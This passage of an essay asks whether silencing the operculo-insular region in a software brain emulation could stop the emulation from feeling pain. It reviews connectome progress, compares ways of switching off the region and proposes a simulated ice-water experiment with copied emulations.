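Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out.

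Silencing a region to prevent pain makes sense only for a brain emulation. A model trained on a person's words could write "that burns" without containing anything that corresponds to the posterior insula. In that case, an engineer would have no region to silence and no good reason to treat the words as a sign of pain.

The table shows what exists for the five species the report covers. The rounded neuron counts come from the report's web edition, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025).

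| Brain | Neurons | Wiring map at the level of synapses | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, in about ten versions | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | Mostly of single circuits |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Cover the whole brain and predict some responses in feeding and grooming |
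| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Detailed cortex with mostly inferred wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | Simplified, run mainly to test the hardware |

The human sample is about 0.00007% of the brain. It contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of them. The sample came from the temporal lobe, so it includes none of the operculo-insular region.

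Larger models have appeared since, including a supercomputer simulation of an entire mouse cortex announced in November 2025 (Dueweke, 2025, *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*). So little of the mouse brain has been mapped that most of the model's wiring must be a statistical guess, which makes it much closer to a simulation than to a copy of any particular mouse's brain.

The company Eon Systems claims to have gone further with the fly. According to Envisioning's newsletter *Neither Artificial Nor Intelligent (132)*, the company connected a model of 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body, which then moved in several lifelike ways. The model has about 89% of the fly's neurons, just short of the 90% that Zanichelli and colleagues require of a "whole brain" model. Lifelike movement doesn't show that activity inside the model matches activity in a living fly, and the lack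 of evidence for that match matters more than the missing neurons.

A human emulation would need about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly has. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the budget for a human wiring map alone at $100 billion and names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier. Even a complete map would leave out much of what affects pain. Electron microscopy shows little about which receptors and chemical messengers each synapse uses, and most models omit neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as the brain's own pain-dampening opioids change how whole populations of neurons respond.

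### The argument for switching the region off

The case for using the operculo-insular region as a virtual painkiller has four steps:

1. The emulation can feel pain if the original could.
2. Pain depends on activity in the operculo-insular region.
3. An engineer can switch that activity off without an unacceptable loss.
4. So switching it off prevents the emulation's pain.

Whether software can feel anything is disputed. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes Sandberg as aiming for an "internal causal structure that is essentially the same as the original brain". According to functionalism, a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, so copying that structure should copy the pain. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum objects that consciousness may depend on the physical workings of neurons, such as the way they convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so,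 an emulation that represents each neuron only by its firing might feel nothing.

If Mandelbaum is right about such emulations, silencing the region would be unnecessary but harmless. A flawed emulation is a bigger concern, because it might feel pain that the original did not. According to Live Science, Sandberg warns that early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations. In people, damage to the operculo-insular region can cause lasting pain, so a scanning error there could conceivably do the same in an emulation. The researchers might not notice, since nothing would be touching the simulated skin.

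The claim that pain depends on the region is the weakest part of the argument. The conclusion follows only if "depends" means that no pain can occur without activity there. The stimulation studies don't show this, and Roger's case doesn't settle it because he kept most of one parietal operculum.

Sparing an emulation from pain would require a slightly weaker claim, however. If an engineer silenced the region for five minutes and prevented the rest of the brain from adapting, pain would only have to depend on the region in a brain that, unlike Roger's, has had no time to compensate. No patient's case rules this out, but the evidence for it is not very strong, because the tests soon after a stroke or during brief stimulation involved damage or disruption on only one side.

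Overconfidence in silencing the region could easily cancel the benefit, and could leave emulations worse off than if nobody had tried to protect them. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its emulation can feel pain, and a 30% chance that all pain depends on this region. If it runs 100 experiments that would hurt a living person, it should expect an average of 50 painful ones without silencing and 35 (100 × 0.5 × 0.7) with it. But if the team feels reassured and runs 200 experiments with silencing, it should expect 70. The benefit disappears above about 143 experiments. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation ignores the possibility that silencing makes the remaining pain milder.

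The region also serves temperature, touch and other bodily sensations, so silencing it might take away an emulated person's feeling of a warm bath along with the pain of a burn. Whether these losses are acceptable depends on what the emulation is for. A scientist testing a new painkiller would be removing the pain they meant to study. An emulation in a virtual world has less need of pain as a warning, because its operator can repair a simulated injury. But a person who expected to live as an emulation might still not want to lose part of their bodily feeling, and should be able to refuse.

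Silencing pain would also leave other kinds of suffering possible. Stimulation of the anterior cingulate and other areas can cause anxiety without pain, and Ars Technica lists a monotonous environment among the things that might harm an emulation.

### What software allows that surgery does not

Removing the whole region from both hemispheres could settle whether pain requires it, but no ethics committee would approve this in a healthy person. The same experiment would be technically easy in a brain emulation. An engineer could stop exactly the region's neurons on both sides without damaging the fibres that pass between them. Clinicians have never had this precision, because electrode current and magnetic pulses spread, and the damage from a stroke follows the territory of blood vessels.

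The engineer could also check that the silencing had worked, because an emulation would provide the firing of every simulated neuron at every moment.

Even if an engineer could silence neurons precisely, they would still need to know which ones to silence. Sites where stimulation causes tingling can be only millimetres from sites where it causes pain, and their positions vary between patients. A cautious engineer would start by silencing a generous area and then shrink it, though this would silence more painless sensations at first.

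Silencing would also be reversible, because an operator could save the emulation's state, silence the region for a few minutes, and then restore the saved state exactly. Freezing plasticity, the changes in connections through which a brain learns and recovers, would stop other areas from slowly taking over, but they could still respond immediately through existing connections. Freezing every kind of plasticity would also disturb normal function, because some synapses routinely weaken and recover within a second.

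Perhaps the greatest advantage is that several copies could start from the same saved state. Roger took his hand out of the ice water sooner in each trial, but he also alternated hands, so the effects of practice, mood and side are hard to separate. With copies, every trial could be that copy's first. If the software contained no random element, any difference between two copies would come from the silencing. The result would still come from one person's brain, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with emulations of other people.

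### Deleting the region, zeroing it or holding it at rest

An engineer could switch off a simulated region in at least three ways: by deleting its neurons, by keeping them but forcing their output to zero, or by holding their output at the level it has when the person is awake and comfortable. These methods could have very different effects.

Neurons in a resting brain still fire, and other areas need that input to work normally. Suppose a cell elsewhere in the brain triggers pain whenever its total input is above 5. It constantly receives 8 units of excitation from other areas. At rest, the operculo-insular region subtracts 4 by exciting inhibitory cells nearby. During a harmful stimulus, the region adds 2 instead, and a separate route adds 1.

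| Region's output | No stimulus | Harmful stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8 − 4 = 4, no pain | 8 + 2 + 1 = 11, pain |
| Zero, or region deleted | 8, pain | 8 + 1 = 9, pain |
| Held at its resting level | 8 − 4 = 4, no pain | 8 − 4 + 1 = 5, no pain |

In this made-up circuit, zeroing the region causes constant pain, while holding it at rest prevents pain. Nobody knows whether the real region restrains pain elsewhere in this way. But strokes there can cause central pain, and a stroke abruptly removes the region's output, as deleting or zeroing it would. Central pain often begins weeks or months after a stroke, which suggests that slower changes also matter. Freezing plasticity might prevent those changes.

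Holding the region at rest is therefore the safest of the three to try first, though it isn't guaranteed to work. If the separate route in the example added 2 units instead of 1, the total would reach 6 and the stimulus would hurt. The resting level must also be recorded while the person has no pain. If they had backache during the recording, the engineer might hold the region in the state that produces it. A constant average firing rate might also not be enough, because other areas may depend on how the region's firing normally varies over time. Replaying a recording of resting activity would preserve that pattern, but it wouldn't match what was happening to the simulated body.

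Deletion and zeroing have the same immediate effect on other areas, since both stop all output. But zeroing is easier to undo, and deleting everything within a volume would also cut fibres that only pass through it.

"Zero output" could mean that the software stops every neuron in the region from firing, or that it blocks only the signals leaving the region. In the second case, the neurons inside can still respond to injury and to one another. If pain arises in this region, blocking only the outgoing signals might leave the pain in place while keeping it from affecting speech or movement. An engineer should therefore stop the neurons from firing.

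### Cutting the input instead

People born with faulty pain-sensing nerve fibres have the most complete loss of pain known, more complete than any caused by damage to the cortex. An emulation needs a simulated body, or at least simulated signals from one, so its operator could omit the signals that those fibres would send.

Withholding the signals from pain-sensing fibres would be much less disruptive than silencing a region of cortex. Most of these fibres are nearly silent in a healthy, comfortable person, so an emulation that never received their signals would be in much the same state as a person who was not in pain. The operator could even damage the simulated body, for example to study how a wound heals, without sending those signals.

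Cutting the input wouldn't help with pain that starts in the brain. If the scanned person had central pain, the emulation might have it too. Silencing cortex might then be worth considering, but the evidence from patients is discouraging, because magnetic stimulation of the posterior insula did not relieve central pain in the São Paulo trial.

### A simulated ice-water test

No surgeon could ethically perform this experiment, which would go roughly as follows. The team emulates a consenting adult and gives the emulation a simulated body, including skin, a heart and sweat glands. It saves the emulation in one comfortable state and makes six copies of that state. Each copy puts its left hand in simulated water for up to five minutes and can take it out at any time. Three copies get water at 0°C and three get water at 33°C. In each group, one copy has the region intact, one has it held at rest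 in the right hemisphere only, and one has it held at rest in both hemispheres. The right hemisphere handles most signals from the left hand.

The team asks each copy how intense the pain is and, separately, how unpleasant it is. It also records how long each copy keeps its hand in the water, its heart rate and how much it sweats. The copies don't know which version they are.

The intact copy in cold water comes first. If it describes no pain, something is wrong with the emulation or its simulated skin, and the rest of the test can't show anything about the region. If it does hurt, the copy with the region silenced on both sides is the most informative:

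| Result in cold water with both sides silenced | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Reports strong, unpleasant pain; withdraws the hand; heart rate rises | The region is not necessary for pain in this brain |
| Reports pain only later, or rates it lower | The region affects how strong pain is, but some pain survives |
| Calls the water painful but says it isn't unpleasant | Something like asymbolia; not pain by IASP's definition if the report is accurate |
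| Reports no pain but feels the touch of the water; shows no withdrawal or bodily response | Good evidence that pain depends on the region |
| Reports no pain, but withdraws the hand and its heart rate rises | Ambiguous |
| Reports no sensation at all, or cannot answer | Silencing has disrupted too much to isolate pain |

The warm-water copies are a control for pain caused by the silencing itself. If the copy with both sides silenced reported burning in harmless water, the silencing would be the cause. Without this control, the team might mistake such pain in ice water for ordinary pain that had survived the silencing.

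If silencing only the right side stopped the pain in the left hand, that would show that the left hemisphere couldn't immediately take over. If the pain stopped only when both sides were silenced, either side would be enough by itself to produce it. That result would also fit the patients with damage on one side, and Roger, who kept part of the region on the left.

The ambiguous result in the table could come from nociception without pain, since the spinal cord can pull a hand away by itself. The copy could equally be suffering but unable to describe it. To report pain, a person has to recognise a sensation, find a word for it and answer a question. Silencing the region might interrupt any of these steps and leave the unpleasantness intact. Ploner's patient, for example, wanted to avoid laser pulses that he didn't recognise as painful. Asking him only whether he felt pain would have missed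 this.

The team could test the copy's preferences as well as listen to what it says. They might offer it a choice between holding its hand in ice water and doing a boring task, to see how much boredom it would accept to avoid the water. They could also switch the region back on and ask what the trial had been like. The copy could answer only if it had formed a memory of the trial, so the team could not freeze plasticity completely. Even then, the copy might have felt pain that the silencing kept it from remembering.

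If the argument's first step is correct, the test can be informative only if at least one copy suffers. Live Science quotes Sandberg as saying that a suffering human emulation "is as bad as a human suffering". It is still an open question whether an emulation may volunteer for severe pain, knowing that its operator will delete it and restore a backup. Restoring the backup would remove the memory, but the copy would already have felt the pain. Each repetition of the test would add another copy that might suffer.

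*The Interests of Digital Minds* describes the "Three Rs" of animal research, which are to replace animals where possible, use fewer of them, and refine the methods to cause less pain. Following these rules, the team could start with mildly cold water and stop if the silenced copy reported clear pain, since that would refute the claim that all pain depends on the region. It would need colder water only if the mild cold didn't hurt, because silencing the region might have raised the copy's pain threshold without eliminating pain.

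Speed is a danger specific to software. Ars Technica suggests that emulated brains could run a million times faster than ours. At that speed, five minutes in ice water would take 0.3 milliseconds, and a copy left in pain by mistake for one second of our time would be in pain for more than 11 days of its own. No human supervisor could react in time, so the team should run the test slowly and build in an automatic stop.

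### Mice, and animals without this cortex

A clear result in a human emulation might not apply to a mouse. Much of the anatomical evidence for a spinothalamic pathway ending in the posterior insula comes from primates. A mouse's insula lies on the side of a smooth brain, with no parietal operculum folded over it, so an engineer couldn't simply copy the boundaries of the human region.

The posterior insula is involved in pain in rodents, and activating its connection to the brainstem makes mice more sensitive to painful stimuli. This doesn't show that pain stops without the posterior insula.

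Experiments in rats suggest that silencing the region would not spare an emulation from all pain. Benison and colleagues (2011), in *Caudal granular insular cortex is sufficient and necessary*, destroyed a small area at the back of the insula in rats with an injured sciatic nerve. The operation gave lasting relief from allodynia, in which a normally harmless touch seems to hurt. But it didn't change how rats without a nerve injury responded to pressure on the skin. If a mouse emulation worked the same way, silencing this area might protect it from one kind of chronic pain but not from the ordinary pain of a pinched tail.

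Some of those responses may be reflexes, which could survive even if the pain had gone, and a mouse can't say whether it is still in pain. Chomanski notes that animal emulations would find it difficult or impossible to communicate their choices. He was writing about legal protection, where someone else could at least act for them, but nobody else can report an animal's pain. A better test of unpleasantness than withdrawal would be whether the emulated mouse learned to avoid the simulated chamber where its tail got pinched, or gave up food to stay out of it. This test requires plasticity, though, and silencing the insula could impair the learning.

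Flies, roundworms and zebrafish larvae are much closer to being emulated than mice, and none of them has an operculo-insular region. Insects and worms have no cerebral cortex, and fish lack the layered kind that contains the insula in mammals. If these animals can feel pain, it arises in some other structure, which an engineer would have to find without help from the human stimulation studies.

British law already protects some animals without this kind of cortex. According to *The Interests of Digital Minds*, it requires a licence for experiments on any living vertebrate or cephalopod, including fish and octopuses. A researcher who applied Sandberg's principle to an emulated fish would have to give it similar protection. Since nobody knows which part of a fish's brain to silence, the practical options are to omit injury signals from the simulated body or to avoid experiments that would hurt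 a real fish.
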